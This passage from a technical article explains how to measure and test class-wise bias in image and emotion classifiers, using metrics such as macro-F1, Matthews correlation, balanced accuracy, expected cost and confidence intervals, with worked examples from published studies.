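*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) objects to averaging F1 over classes, whether with equal weights or by prevalence. Recall is a share of the pictures that belong to a class, and precision is a share of the pictures that received its label, but F1 is a share of (n<sub>k</sub> + m<sub>k</sub>) / 2, which doesn't correspond to any actual group of pictures. This is a fair objection about meaning, since the macro-recall of 0.66 is the chance that a random picture from a random class is labeled correctly, while the macro-F1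 of 0.69 has no such simple interpretation. Macro-F1 is still useful as a warning because it falls when any class has poor recall or poor precision.

### Matthews correlation

Some evaluators prefer a measure that starts from accuracy and subtracts what guessing would achieve. Write p<sub>k</sub> for the prevalence of class k and b<sub>k</sub> for the share of pictures that the classifier labels k. A program that gave out labels in those proportions without looking at the pictures would be right Σ p<sub>k</sub>b<sub>k</sub> of the time. The Matthews correlation coefficient is

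MCC = (accuracy − Σ p<sub>k</sub>b<sub>k</sub>) / √((1 − Σ p<sub>k</sub>²) × (1 − Σ b<sub>k</sub>²))

For the camera, guessing would be right 69.5% of the time, so the numerator is 0.914 − 0.695 = 0.219. The denominator is √(0.335 × 0.272) = 0.302, so the score is 0.73. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0 on average, regardless of how many classes there are or how common each one is.

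That fixed zero is the main argument for it. Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*, simulated a model that knows the answer half the time and otherwise guesses according to how common each answer is. On two-way questions about pictures it scored about 75% on accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro-F1. Matthews correlation gave the more natural 0.5, and so did informedness, a related measure that Vickers and colleagues favour. (An evaluator can get a similar correction from balanced accuracy by subtracting 1 / K and dividing by 1 − 1 / K.)

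Correcting for guesses does not make the classes count equally, though. When the camera's classifier misclassifies every fox, its Matthews correlation falls only from 0.73 to 0.69. Opitz adds that Matthews correlation cannot be split into a contribution from each class, that an extra error can sometimes raise it, and that its formula favours classifiers that predict some classes more often than others, whatever the true mix of classes.

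Informedness can also hide poor performance on rare classes, because its formula weights each class by how often the model predicts it. Vickers and colleagues tested a real model on questions about pictures, with 5,336 possible answers. Its accuracy was 66.9% and its informedness 64.6%, but its macro-F1 and a version of Matthews correlation averaged over the answers were both only 10.8%. They call the low scores unfair to a model that handles popular answers well, but the scores are useful to someone who cares about the obscure answers, because they show that the model seldom gets those right.

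### Sixteen models and the emotions that pictures evoke

*Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) offers a good test of how much the average matters. The researchers showed pictures to 16 vision-language models, which process images and text together, and asked each model which emotion the picture would evoke in an average person. None of the models had been trained on the task. The pictures came from three sets that psychologists had built for research, in which dozens of people rated each picture for each emotion on a numerical scale. The emotion with the highest average rating served as the correct label.

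One of the sets is the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), a collection of everyday and emotionally charged scenes. The test uses 692 of its pictures, and 372 of them are labeled "happiness", so a program that always gave that answer would be 53.8% accurate. The two models compared below were tested in March 2026. The F1 scores are those published by Nowicki and colleagues, multiplied by 100, and the numbers of correct answers are calculated from the recalls in their supplement.

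| Emotion | Pictures | F1, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | F1, GPT-5.4 | Correct, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | Correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 372 | 87.4 | 82.6 | 315 | 284 |
| Sadness | 103 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 62 | 54 |
| Disgust | 67 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 47 | 47 |
| Fear | 67 | 61.9 | 55.0 | 60 | 63 |
| Surprise | 61 | 10.8 | 27.4 | 4 | 13 |
| Anger | 22 | 0 | 18.2 | 0 | 3 |

Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, a model from Google, has the highest weighted F1 of all 16, at 68.5, yet it did not recognise a single angry picture. Nowicki and colleagues do not report macro-F1, but it is easy to calculate from their class scores, and it puts OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ahead:

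| Measure (%) | Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | GPT-5.4 | Always "happiness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.5 | 67.1 | 53.8 |
| Weighted F1 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 37.6 |
| Macro-F1 (calculated) | 46.4 | 50.4 | 11.7 |
| Balanced accuracy (calculated) | 51.9 | 54.7 | 16.7 |

Neither ranking is a mistake. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview gets 39 more pictures right on happiness and sadness, and GPT-5.4 gets 15 more right on fear, surprise and anger. (The gap on anger is three pictures, which chance could easily produce.)

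Weighting classes equally also has a weakness, because one picture in a small class can change which model leads. This happens on a second set, the Nencki Affective Picture System. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview again has the best weighted F1, at 84.2, but Qwen-VL-2.5-72B, an open model, leads on macro-F1, with 58.6 to Gemini's 57.1. The set has only seven angry pictures, and Qwen recognised one of them. Because anger makes up a sixth of the average, that one correct answer adds about three points to Qwen's macro-F1. Without it, Qwen would score about 55.6, below Gemini.

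The third set has 480 AI-generated images and 12 emotions, and here Gemini-3-Flash-Preview does badly on the common class, recognising only 25 of the 150 images labelled "joy". Its weighted F1 is 61.0, well below the 70.7 of Kimi-VL-A3B-16B, a smaller open model, but its macro-F1 is slightly higher, at 64.2 against 62.2. Weighted F1 therefore makes a model look better than macro-F1 does only if the model does well on the common classes.

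Refusals can distort class scores too. GPT-4.1, an older model in the same study, declined to classify 34 IAPS pictures because of its safety filters, and the published scores leave those pictures out. The counts show that 21 of the 34 were labelled "surprise", about a third of that class. The model's published recall on surprise is 17.5%, or 7 of 40. Counting refusals as wrong answers would lower it to 11.5%, or 7 of 61. Giving refusals their own column in the confusion matrix lets readers calculate recall either way. Nowicki and colleagues also compare all the models on the pictures that the older ones accepted, and report that their main conclusions hold.

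Averaged over the 16 models, F1 on IAPS was 78 for happiness but about 12 for anger and for surprise. Nowicki and colleagues warn that the low scores may be due to the pictures as much as the models, since a still picture seldom makes people clearly angry. They describe a picture of two nude men that raters scored high on surprise, probably in part because the list of labels had no better option, such as sexual arousal.

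### Twelve emotions in abstract art

The imbalance is more severe in *Beyond Vision-Language Models* (Mai, Nguyen and Takeda, 2026), which uses 5,532 abstract artworks, each labelled with one of 12 emotions. More than half are labelled "calm" and only two "glad". The paper compares vision-language models, which see the artwork and choose an emotion, with its own method, which describes each artwork by features such as colour, brushwork and the things it depicts. This method learns from 4,426 of the artworks which features go with which emotions. A two-step version first predicts whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant and intense or subdued, then picks an emotion within that group. The remaining 1,106 artworks were the test set.

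| Emotion | Artworks in all | F1, InternVL3.5-8B | F1, basic method | F1, two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2,872 | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.733 |
| Excited | 1,240 | 0.626 | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| Contentment | 692 | 0 | 0.280 | 0.272 |
| Sad | 216 | 0.287 | 0.158 | 0.247 |
| Alarmed | 207 | 0.371 | 0.232 | 0.317 |
| Frustrated | 157 | 0.051 | 0.125 | 0.254 |
| Happy | 50 | 0.263 | 0.095 | 0.118 |
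| Annoyed | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bored | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aroused | 24 | 0.091 | 0 | 0 |
| Tired | 19 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 |
| Glad | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

InternVL3.5-8B was the best of the six vision-language models. The basic method had higher accuracy than InternVL3.5-8B (57.7% versus 54.9%) and higher weighted F1 (0.571 versus 0.536), but lower macro-F1 (0.187 versus 0.206). Much of the basic method's advantage came from "contentment", the third most common label, which InternVL3.5-8B never got right. The two-step method scored highest on all three measures, with an accuracy of 59.1% and a macro-F1 of 0.214.

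Even so, the two-step method scores zero on five of the 12 emotions. Those five make up 1.8% of the artworks, so failing on all of them lowers accuracy by only about two points, but it limits macro-F1 to at most 7/12, or 0.58, however well the method does on the rest. Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline of always answering "calm", which would be right about 52% of the time if the test set has the same mix of emotions as the whole collection. Five of the six vision-language models were right less often than that.

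The test set contains at most two artworks labelled "glad" and may contain none. If a class has no test pictures and the classifier never predicts it, its F1 is 0 / 0, which Opitz and Burst set to zero by convention. Leaving out "glad" would raise the two-step method's macro-F1 from 0.214 to 0.233 without changing any of its answers. Readers can allow for this only if the evaluator publishes the number of test pictures in every class.

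### What happens when classes are split or merged

Balanced accuracy gives every class the same weight, so it depends on how the classes are defined. If the camera's developers split "empty" into "empty by day" and "empty by night", which the classifier can tell apart perfectly, balanced accuracy rises from 66% to (98 + 98 + 80 + 20) / 4, or 74%. If they merge deer and foxes into "animal" instead, recall on animals is 143 of 200 and balanced accuracy is 85%. The classifier is no better at finding foxes in either case. Accuracy does not change with the split, because the two new classes together carry the same weight as the old one.

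The emotion sets are a real example of this. IAPS has one plainly positive label out of six, "happiness", while the AI-generated set has seven out of 12, including awe, amusement and two kinds of love. Equal weights therefore give positive emotions 17% of the average on IAPS and 58% on the AI-generated set, although nobody decided that they should matter more there.

Scores can also be weighted unintentionally within a class. Maier-Hein and colleagues warn against ignoring the structure of the data when combining scores, for example when patients contribute different numbers of images. In the wood, a fox that sat in front of the camera for 25 pictures would make up half of the fox class, so recall on foxes would depend largely on how well the classifier recognized that one animal.

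### Choosing weights from prevalence and cost

Choosing the weights deliberately answers the objection. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for every task in which the classifier must choose a label, and advises against both F1 and Matthews correlation. Expected cost is the average given earlier, in which each kind of mistake has a penalty and each class counts in proportion to its prevalence. That prevalence should be the one expected in use, which may differ from the prevalence in the test set.

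Suppose a ranger looks through the "deer" and "fox" folders and corrects any mistakes, but never opens the "empty" folder. Each wrong picture that the ranger sees costs one unit of effort. A deer lost among the empty frames costs 2 units, and a lost fox, the animal the survey is about, costs 20. The developers offer a second classifier that is quicker to report an animal:

| True class | Predicted empty | Predicted deer | Predicted fox |
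|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 700 | 60 | 40 |
| Deer | 12 | 126 | 12 |
| Fox | 10 | 10 | 30 |

For every 1,000 pictures, the original classifier gets a penalty of 16 units for misfiled empty frames, 27 × 2 + 3 = 57 for deer and 30 × 20 + 10 = 610 for foxes, or 683 in all. The second classifier's penalty is 100 + 36 + 210 = 346. The calculation for the quiet spot uses the same rates of confusion with a class mix of 95% empty frames, 4% deer and 1% foxes.

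| Measure | Original classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.4% | 85.6% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 77% |
| Cost per 1,000 pictures in the wood | 683 | 346 |
| Cost per 1,000 pictures at the quiet spot | 156 | 170 |

In the wood, the second classifier halves the cost, although it is less accurate. At the quiet spot, the original has a slightly lower cost, because the second one's false alarms add up and there are few foxes to miss. The second classifier would have the higher balanced accuracy at both. Splitting the empty frames into day and night would not change any of these costs, as long as confusing the two has no cost.

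Sources disagree about whether balanced accuracy is already a cost of this kind. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows that the balanced error rate, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy, is a special case of expected cost. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) lists balanced accuracy, along with Matthews correlation, among the measures that do not correspond to any fixed set of costs and benefits. Both are right, because balanced accuracy weights each error in inverse proportion to the prevalence of its class, and those weights are fixed for a given test set but change when prevalence does. In the wood, an error on a fox counts 16 times as much as an error on an empty frame. On a test set from the quiet spot it would count 95 times as much, even though a fox matters no more to the ranger there.

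A more practical difficulty is that nobody may know what cost to assign to a lost fox. The evaluator can instead work out the cost at which the choice of classifier would change. In the wood, the second classifier has the lower total cost if a lost fox costs more than about 3 units, and at the quiet spot if it costs more than about 24. The ranger may not be able to name an exact cost, but can probably say whether it is above 3.

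The same approach works for emotions, where weights are even harder to choose. On the IAPS pictures, GPT-5.4 makes 39 more errors than Gemini-3-Flash-Preview on happiness and sadness and 15 fewer on fear, surprise and anger. If errors within each group are equally serious, GPT-5.4 is the better choice when an error in the second group is more than 2.6 times (39 / 15) as serious as one in the first. Balanced accuracy gives an error on anger 17 times the weight of an error on happiness, only because the set has 22 angry pictures and 372 happy ones.

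## Measuring the gap between classes and ruling out chance

To show class-wise bias, an evaluator has to measure the gap between the classes' scores, then check that a classifier that treats all classes alike would be unlikely to produce a gap that large by chance. An average of the scores doesn't measure this gap, however the classes are weighted.

### Measures of spread

Write r<sub>k</sub> for the recall of class k, and r̄ for the plain average of the K recalls, which is balanced accuracy. The common measures of spread are

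worst-class recall = the lowest r<sub>k</sub>

best-to-worst gap = highest r<sub>k</sub> − lowest r<sub>k</sub>

standard deviation = √((1 / K) × Σ (r<sub>k</sub> − r̄)²)

worst-m mean = the average of the m lowest r<sub>k</sub>

For the camera in the wood, with recalls of 98%, 80% and 20%, worst-class recall is 20%, the gap is 78 points and the standard deviation is 33 points. With more classes, the measures can disagree. Two invented classifiers for ten classes show how:

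| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | nine at 85%, one at 35% | five at 95%, five at 65% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-class recall | 35% | 65% |
| Best-to-worst gap | 50 points | 30 points |
| Standard deviation | 15 points | 15 points |
| Mean of the worst three | 68% | 65% |
| Harmonic mean of the recalls | 74% | 77% |

Worst-class recall and the gap depend on only one or two classes, so they reveal A's failure but would be the same if B had one weak class instead of five. The standard deviation uses every class, but one very bad class can produce the same value as many mediocre ones, and an unusually good class also increases it. The mean of the worst three is a compromise, though here it makes A look slightly better than B.

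In *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) propose several worst-case measures that need no new data. Some measure performance on groups of related classes, to show whether a model is exceptionally bad at, say, reptiles in general.

*No One Left Behind* recommends the lowest recall and the harmonic mean of all the recalls, because classes with zero recall barely lower the arithmetic mean. But a single class with zero recall makes the harmonic mean zero, however well the classifier does on the others.

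Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, used worst-m means to test CLIP, a model from 2021 that labels a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class. The test was on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the wording of the texts made a difference:

| Text for each class | Worst 5 | Worst 10 | Worst 50 | Worst 100 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
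| Class name alone | 0% | 0% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 64.1% |
| "A photo of a" + class name | 0% | 3.2% | 13.3% | 20.9% | 66.8% |
| Many such phrases combined | 0% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 21.3% | 68.2% |

Combining phrases raised overall accuracy but lowered the mean accuracy of the ten worst classes, from 16 correct answers in 500 to 6 in 500. This is weak evidence that combining phrases harms the worst classes, because the counts are small and the ten worst classes improved slightly with a larger version of CLIP. The mean of the worst 100 classes is much steadier because it is based on 5,000 pictures.

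The most stable of these summaries sorts the classes by recall, splits them into easy, medium and hard thirds, and averages the recall within each third. But it doesn't show the recall of individual classes.

### A thousand classes of equal size

*Classes Are Not Equal* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divides classes into thirds to study an accuracy gap that isn't caused by some classes being rare. ImageNet's training set is nearly balanced, and its usual test set has 50 pictures of each class, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal. ResNet-50, a standard network from the 2010s, still scored 100% on "ostrich" and 16% on "screen".

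| Network | All | Easy | Medium | Hard | Best class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.8% | 93.1% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 100% | 16% |
| ResNet-101 | 79.4% | 94.1% | 82.6% | 61.5% | 100% | 16% |
| ViT-B | 83.6% | 95.4% | 86.6% | 68.9% | 100% | 20% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 59.8% | 84.3% | 61.8% | 33.4% | 100% | 0% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 version | 62.3% | 83.6% | 63.1% | 40.3% | 100% | 0% |

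(ResNet-50's own results decided which classes were easy or hard for the first three rows, and those of CLIP's ResNet-50 version did so for the other two.)

Cui and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap inside the networks. A network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer uses them to choose a label. When some classes are rare in training, the final layer tends to favour the common ones, but here its weights were about equally large for every class. The gap also remained when the researchers replaced the final layer with a vote among the 20 training pictures with the most similar features. They concluded that the problem was in the features.

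The features of hard classes vary more than those of easy ones. An ostrich looks much the same in most photos, but "velvet" covers bags, clothes for people and clothes for pets, which all resemble other classes. Cui and colleagues connect this variation to training using an identity that holds once training has converged. The probabilities the network gives a class, added up over all the training pictures, equal the number of training pictures in that class. If a class has 1,000 training pictures and the probabilities it gets on pictures of other classes add up to 300, only 700 is left for its own pictures, an average of 70% each. Confusion and low scores therefore go together, but we can't tell from the identity alone which causes the other.

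Some of the gap comes from labels that overlap in meaning. On Beyer and colleagues' relabelled test set, which allows several correct labels per picture, the worst class scored 45% instead of 16%.

A newer experiment supports the explanation based on varied features. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to separate a class from its rivals by a wider margin if its features varied more. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, this raised recall on the hard third of the classes by 3.7 points, while using the same margin for every class lowered it by 0.2 points. Adding a second component that pulls each class's features closer together raised the gain to 5.2 points.

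### Has the gap narrowed?

A change in training can narrow the gap between classes when it is measured in one unit but not in another. The table below compares two changes on ImageNet. Cui and colleagues trained ViT-B on pictures altered and mixed in several ways, and Zhu and colleagues applied their full method to a similar network. The last column is calculated from the published recalls.

| Change | Third | Recall before | Recall after | Gain in points | Errors removed |
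|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and mixed pictures | Easy | 94.0% | 95.4% | 1.4 | 23% |
| | Medium | 84.1% | 86.6% | 2.5 | 16% |
| | Hard | 64.2% | 68.9% | 4.7 | 13% |
| Wider margins | Easy | 94.5% | 94.8% | 0.3 | 5% |
| | Medium | 83.9% | 85.3% | 1.4 | 9% |
| | Hard | 62.7% | 66.1% | 3.4 | 9% |

Cui and colleagues count the first change as a gain in fairness because accuracy rose by the most points on hard classes. But errors fell by a larger proportion on easy classes, so the ratio of the hard-class error rate to the easy-class error rate rose from 6.0 to 6.8. The second change reduces both the difference in accuracy and the ratio of error rates. Cui and colleagues also tried giving hard classes more weight when training ResNet-50. This raised accuracy on the hard third of classes by about two points but lowered it by about 1.5 points on each of the other thirds, and overall accuracy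 fell slightly.

Measures that combine several kinds of spread need particular care. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 networks on ImageNet and found that the more accurate ones generally had better "class balance". Models that combine images and text averaged 0.90 on this score, against 0.79 for comparable standard networks. The score is

class balance = √((1 − standard deviation of recall) × (1 − standard deviation of confidence))

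where confidence is the average probability that the model gives the correct label in each class. A model with the same confidence on every class could score 0.90 with a standard deviation of recall as high as 19 points, since 0.90² = 0.81. The thirds reported by Cui and colleagues imply a standard deviation of at least 21 points for CLIP's ResNet-50 version and at least 14 for the ordinary ResNet-50. (Replacing each class's recall with the average of its third can only reduce the spread.) The high class-balance score is therefore no proof that such models recognise all classes about equally well.

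The networks in this experiment by Zhu and colleagues and in the table from Cui and colleagues date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's best models perform. The problem of distinguishing such gaps from chance is the same for any model.

### What chance alone produces

The 50 test pictures of a class are a sample of the pictures that someone could have collected, so another 50 would give a somewhat different recall. If the pictures are independent, the standard error of a recall r measured on n pictures is √(r(1 − r) / n), which is 5.9 points for a recall of 78% and 50 pictures. With 1,000 classes, some will have a measured recall far below their true recall just by chance.

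Suppose a classifier has a true recall of exactly 78% on every ImageNet class. The binomial distribution gives the spread that an evaluator should expect to see:

| Measure | Equal classifier | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst class | usually 56% to 60% | 16% |
| Best class | usually 94% to 96% | 100% |
| Best-to-worst gap | about 37 points | 84 points |
| Standard deviation | about 6 points | at least 14 points |
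| Easy, medium and hard thirds | 84%, 78%, 72% | 93%, 81%, 59% |

The equal classifier has no class-wise bias, yet its worst class trails its best by 37 points. ResNet-50's gap is much larger. A class with a true recall of 78% would score 16% or below in fewer than one in a billion billion tests.

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for classifiers that return a list of possible labels. On 196 kinds of car, CLIP's lists contained the right label for 90% of pictures overall but only 18% in the worst class. The paper compares the 18% with a "null floor" of 56%, a benchmark for how low the worst class could fall by chance.

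*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that different networks have very similar patterns of class recall on the same dataset, and suggested that a class is hard when another class has very similar features. This agreement makes accidents of training an unlikely explanation for the gaps between classes. It doesn't rule out an unlucky set of test pictures, because all the networks were tested on the same ones.

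Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied how chance inflates measures of spread. They compared groups of people, but the mathematics is the same for classes. On average,

observed variance = true variance + average of the squared standard errors

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The evaluator can therefore estimate the chance part and subtract it. For ResNet-50, the thirds alone imply a variance of at least 194 squared points, of which chance accounts for about 31. That leaves 163, or a standard deviation of at least 12.8 points.

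In simulations, Lum and colleagues found that chance also inflates the best-to-worst gap and the other common measures of spread. When they divided 5,000 cases into more, smaller groups, every measure rose further above its true value. A spread measured on 40 small classes therefore can't be compared directly with one measured on 15 larger ones.

### An interval for each class

For a single class, the evaluator can report a range of true recalls that fit the result. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it works for small classes and extreme scores:

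(r + z² / 2n ± z × √(r(1 − r) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

Here r is the measured recall, n is the support, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If evaluators used this method on many independent samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true recall. The table includes two more results for ResNet-50, from Cui and colleagues' tests on types of aircraft and dishes of food. The number of correct answers is the published recall multiplied by the size of the class.

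| Class | Correct | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty frames in the wood | 784 of 800 | 98% | 97% to 99% |
| Deer | 120 of 150 | 80% | 73% to 86% |
| Foxes | 10 of 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| ImageNet's "screen" | 8 of 50 | 16% | 8% to 29% |
| Worst type of aircraft | 3 of 33 | 9% | 3% to 24% |
| Worst dish | 138 of 250 | 55% | 49% to 61% |
| Any class with no correct answers | 0 of 22 | 0% | 0% to 15% |
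| Any class with no correct answers | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0% to 35% |

The camera's recall is 60 points lower on foxes than on deer. The standard error of that difference is 13 points, found by squaring the two classes' standard errors, adding the squares and taking the square root. A gap this large relative to its standard error is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The last two rows match the sizes of the anger classes in the emotion study by Nowicki and colleagues. A model that recognises none of seven angry pictures could still have a true recall of one in three.

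### Bootstrap intervals

Measures such as macro-F1 have no simple interval formula, so evaluators often use the bootstrap. From each class's n pictures, they draw n at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some pictures repeat and others are left out. They recalculate the score on the drawn pictures and repeat this a thousand times or more. The interval is the range of the middle 95% of the scores. To compare two classifiers, evaluators should score both on the same redrawn pictures each time and take the difference, which cancels some of the random variation caused by which pictures are drawn.

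The bootstrap can't correct for a sample that is too small to contain any successes. If a classifier gets none of seven pictures right, every redrawn set also scores zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

It also fails for measures of spread. The original sample has already pushed the class scores apart by chance, and each redraw pushes them further. Around the true recall r, a redrawn recall has a variance of

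2r(1 − r) / n − r(1 − r) / n²

which is almost twice that of the original measurement. For the equal classifier on ImageNet, the worst class in a redrawn set would typically score around 50%, even though the true figure is 78%.

Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 cases, all with a true score of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. They repeated the test 1,000 times and calculated a 95% bootstrap interval for the variance each time. None of the ordinary intervals contained zero, and subtracting the chance part once from each redrawn result did not help. When they subtracted the larger amount implied by the formula above, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero. When true scores ranged from 10% to 90%, the ordinary intervals contained the true variance in 15% of the tests, compared with 68% for the single subtraction and 95% for the larger one.

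The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The ordinary intervals indicated that recall differed between racial groups and between age groups. The corrected intervals included zero, so the data were compatible with no difference.

### Testing many classes at once

An evaluator who tests 1,000 classes separately will get false alarms. Suppose the evaluator flags a class if a score that low would occur less than 5% of the time in a class with the overall recall of 78%. With 50 pictures per class, this means flagging every class at 66% or below. A classifier with a true recall of 78% in every class would still have about 35 classes flagged, and a report could list them as evidence of bias.

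The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of classes tested. With 1,000 classes, the evaluator flags only scores that would occur less than 0.005% of the time, which here means 52% or lower. The chance of any false alarm is then under 5%. The same correction widens the interval for "screen" from 8–29% to 4–45%, which is still far below the average.

However, the evaluator will miss many classes with moderate problems. A class with a true recall of 60%, for example, would usually score above 52% and not be flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is often more useful for choosing classes to inspect more closely. For each class, the evaluator calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a score at least as low as the one observed if the class's true recall equaled the overall recall. The evaluator then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest,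 finds the last position i at which the p-value is no more than 5% × i / K, and flags every class up to and including that position. If the tests are independent, about 5% or fewer of the flagged classes will be false alarms on average.

### Picking hard classes on one half, scoring them on the other

Choosing the worst classes and reporting their scores from the same test makes them look worse than they are, because the choice favours classes whose test pictures happened to be unusually hard. A fair estimate needs pictures that weren't used to choose the classes. If no new ones are available, the evaluator can split each class's pictures at random into two halves, choose the worst classes on one half and measure their recall on the other.

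For the equal classifier, with 25 pictures per class in each half, the ten worst classes would average about 54% on the first half. On the second half they would average 78%, and the apparent problem would vanish. Classes that are truly hard stay low on the second half. The evaluator can then swap the halves and average the two results, so that every picture contributes to the score. (When there are several pictures of the same animal or patient, they should all go into the same half.)

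ResNet-50's thirds have this flaw because Cui and colleagues used the same test results to sort the classes and to score them. The effect is small because the true differences between classes are large. A rough calculation from the variances above suggests that the hard third would score about three points higher on new pictures, or around 62%. For ViT-B and ResNet-101, ranking the classes by ResNet-50's results removes the luck specific to each network, but not the luck that comes from testing them all on the same pictures.

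*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) covers the harder case where nobody has listed the groups in advance. Its method first estimates how the expected error varies with chosen attributes of the inputs, then calculates a corrected estimate of performance on the worst subgroup. The method needs more data as the model of those errors becomes more complex.

### How many pictures a class needs

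Measuring a class's recall to within d with 95% confidence takes about 1 / d² pictures of that class, where d is a fraction. That comes to 100 pictures for a margin of 10 percentage points and 400 for 5 points. ImageNet's 50 pictures per class give a margin of about 14 points. The rule assumes a recall near 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. If recall is near 10% or 90%, about a third as many pictures are enough.

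Comparing two classes takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of D at the usual 5% level, each class needs up to about 4 / D² pictures. The Bonferroni correction raises the number further:

| True difference in recall | One comparison | 20 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 45 | 85 | 135 |
| 20 points | 100 | 190 | 300 |
| 10 points | 400 | 750 | 1,200 |

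Many rare classes will never reach these numbers. Jeon and colleagues set aside species with fewer than ten pictures, but even with ten, a recall of 50% has an interval from 24% to 76%. Dropping small classes isn't a good solution because it leaves out those who may already be overlooked, as Lum and colleagues point out about small groups of people. The evaluator can instead publish the count and interval for each class, or merge related classes if they decide to do so before seeing the results. If the interval for foxes is wide, the ranger at least knows to collect more pictures of them.

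All these numbers assume that the pictures are independent. If the 50 fox pictures came from ten visits, and the classifier got either all or none of the five pictures from each visit right, the evaluator would have only ten independent observations. Getting two of the ten visits right still gives a recall of 20%, but the interval widens from 11–33% to 6–51%.

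## Finding bias in the pattern of errors

Recall shows how often a classifier misses a class, but not which labels it gives instead. Two classes can therefore have the same recall while their errors have very different consequences.

Suppose a model labels 100 pleasant and 100 unpleasant pictures, using four pleasant emotions and four unpleasant ones, and labels 60 of each kind correctly. When it gets a pleasant picture wrong, it usually picks another pleasant label, such as "awe" instead of "amusement". It does this for 35 of the 40 errors and picks an unpleasant label for the other 5. But it gives a pleasant label to 25 of the 40 unpleasant pictures it gets wrong. Recall is 60% for both kinds of picture, so neither the gap nor worst-class recall reveals this bias. An app that relied on this model to hide upsetting pictures would let a quarter of them through.

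### Errors between pleasant and unpleasant emotions

Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, measure this kind of error with two shares:

positive sentiment bias = unpleasant pictures given a pleasant label / all unpleasant pictures

negative sentiment bias = pleasant pictures given an unpleasant label / all pleasant pictures

For the invented model these are 25% and 5%. Choosing among the eight labels at random would give 50% for both. The two figures therefore depend partly on accuracy, and the difference between them shows the direction of the bias in the errors.

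Bhattacharyya and Wang tested seven models on pictures labelled with the emotion they evoke. When the question included the list of eight emotions, the models leaned towards pleasant labels. When they could answer with any word, all except GPT-4o leaned towards unpleasant ones. Part of this reversal may come from the scoring, which assigned each free answer to the listed emotion closest to it in meaning.

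The mood suggested in the prompt also affected the models' labels. When the prompt described the model as a pessimistic person who felt especially sad that day, the models gave nearly all the pictures unpleasant labels, most often "sadness". An optimistic description sharply increased the bias toward positive sentiment. The bias therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and an evaluator should measure it with the wording that users will use.

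The study also checked whether the errors were real. Human raters looked at about 500 of them and chose between the model's label and the dataset's. When the two labels differed in sentiment, the raters usually sided with the dataset. When both labels were equally pleasant and equally intense, as with "fear" and "anger", they preferred the model's label more often. Sentiment bias counts only errors of the first kind, so disputed labels distort it less than they distort recall. (The rates themselves are probably higher than on ordinary pictures, because for the two largest collections the researchers kept only pictures that another classifier had got wrong or was unsure about.)

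Precision and recall also give some indication of which way a model's errors lean. The models' precision on "anger" was between 85% and 97%, but their recall was between 3% and 23%, so they seldom used the label and were usually right when they did. An evaluator has to read the "anger" row of the confusion matrix to find out which labels the models gave the other angry pictures.

### Rare emotions mistaken for common ones

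Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, publish such a matrix for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, on short video clips of people's faces. The clips come from a collection with 11 emotions, some much rarer than others. The researchers built a balanced test set with 45 clips of each emotion, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy and a model gains nothing by favouring the common emotions. These are eight of the 11 rows:

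| True emotion (45 clips each) | Correct | Labelled "neutral" | Labelled "sadness" | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | 2 | 26 | 12 | 5 |
| Contempt | 3 | 26 | 4 | 12 |
| Helplessness | 0 | 25 | 9 | 11 |
| Anxiety | 3 | 19 | 4 | 19 |
| Fear | 18 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Happiness | 21 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
| Sadness | 28 | 8 | – | 9 |
| Neutral | 29 | – | 4 | 12 |

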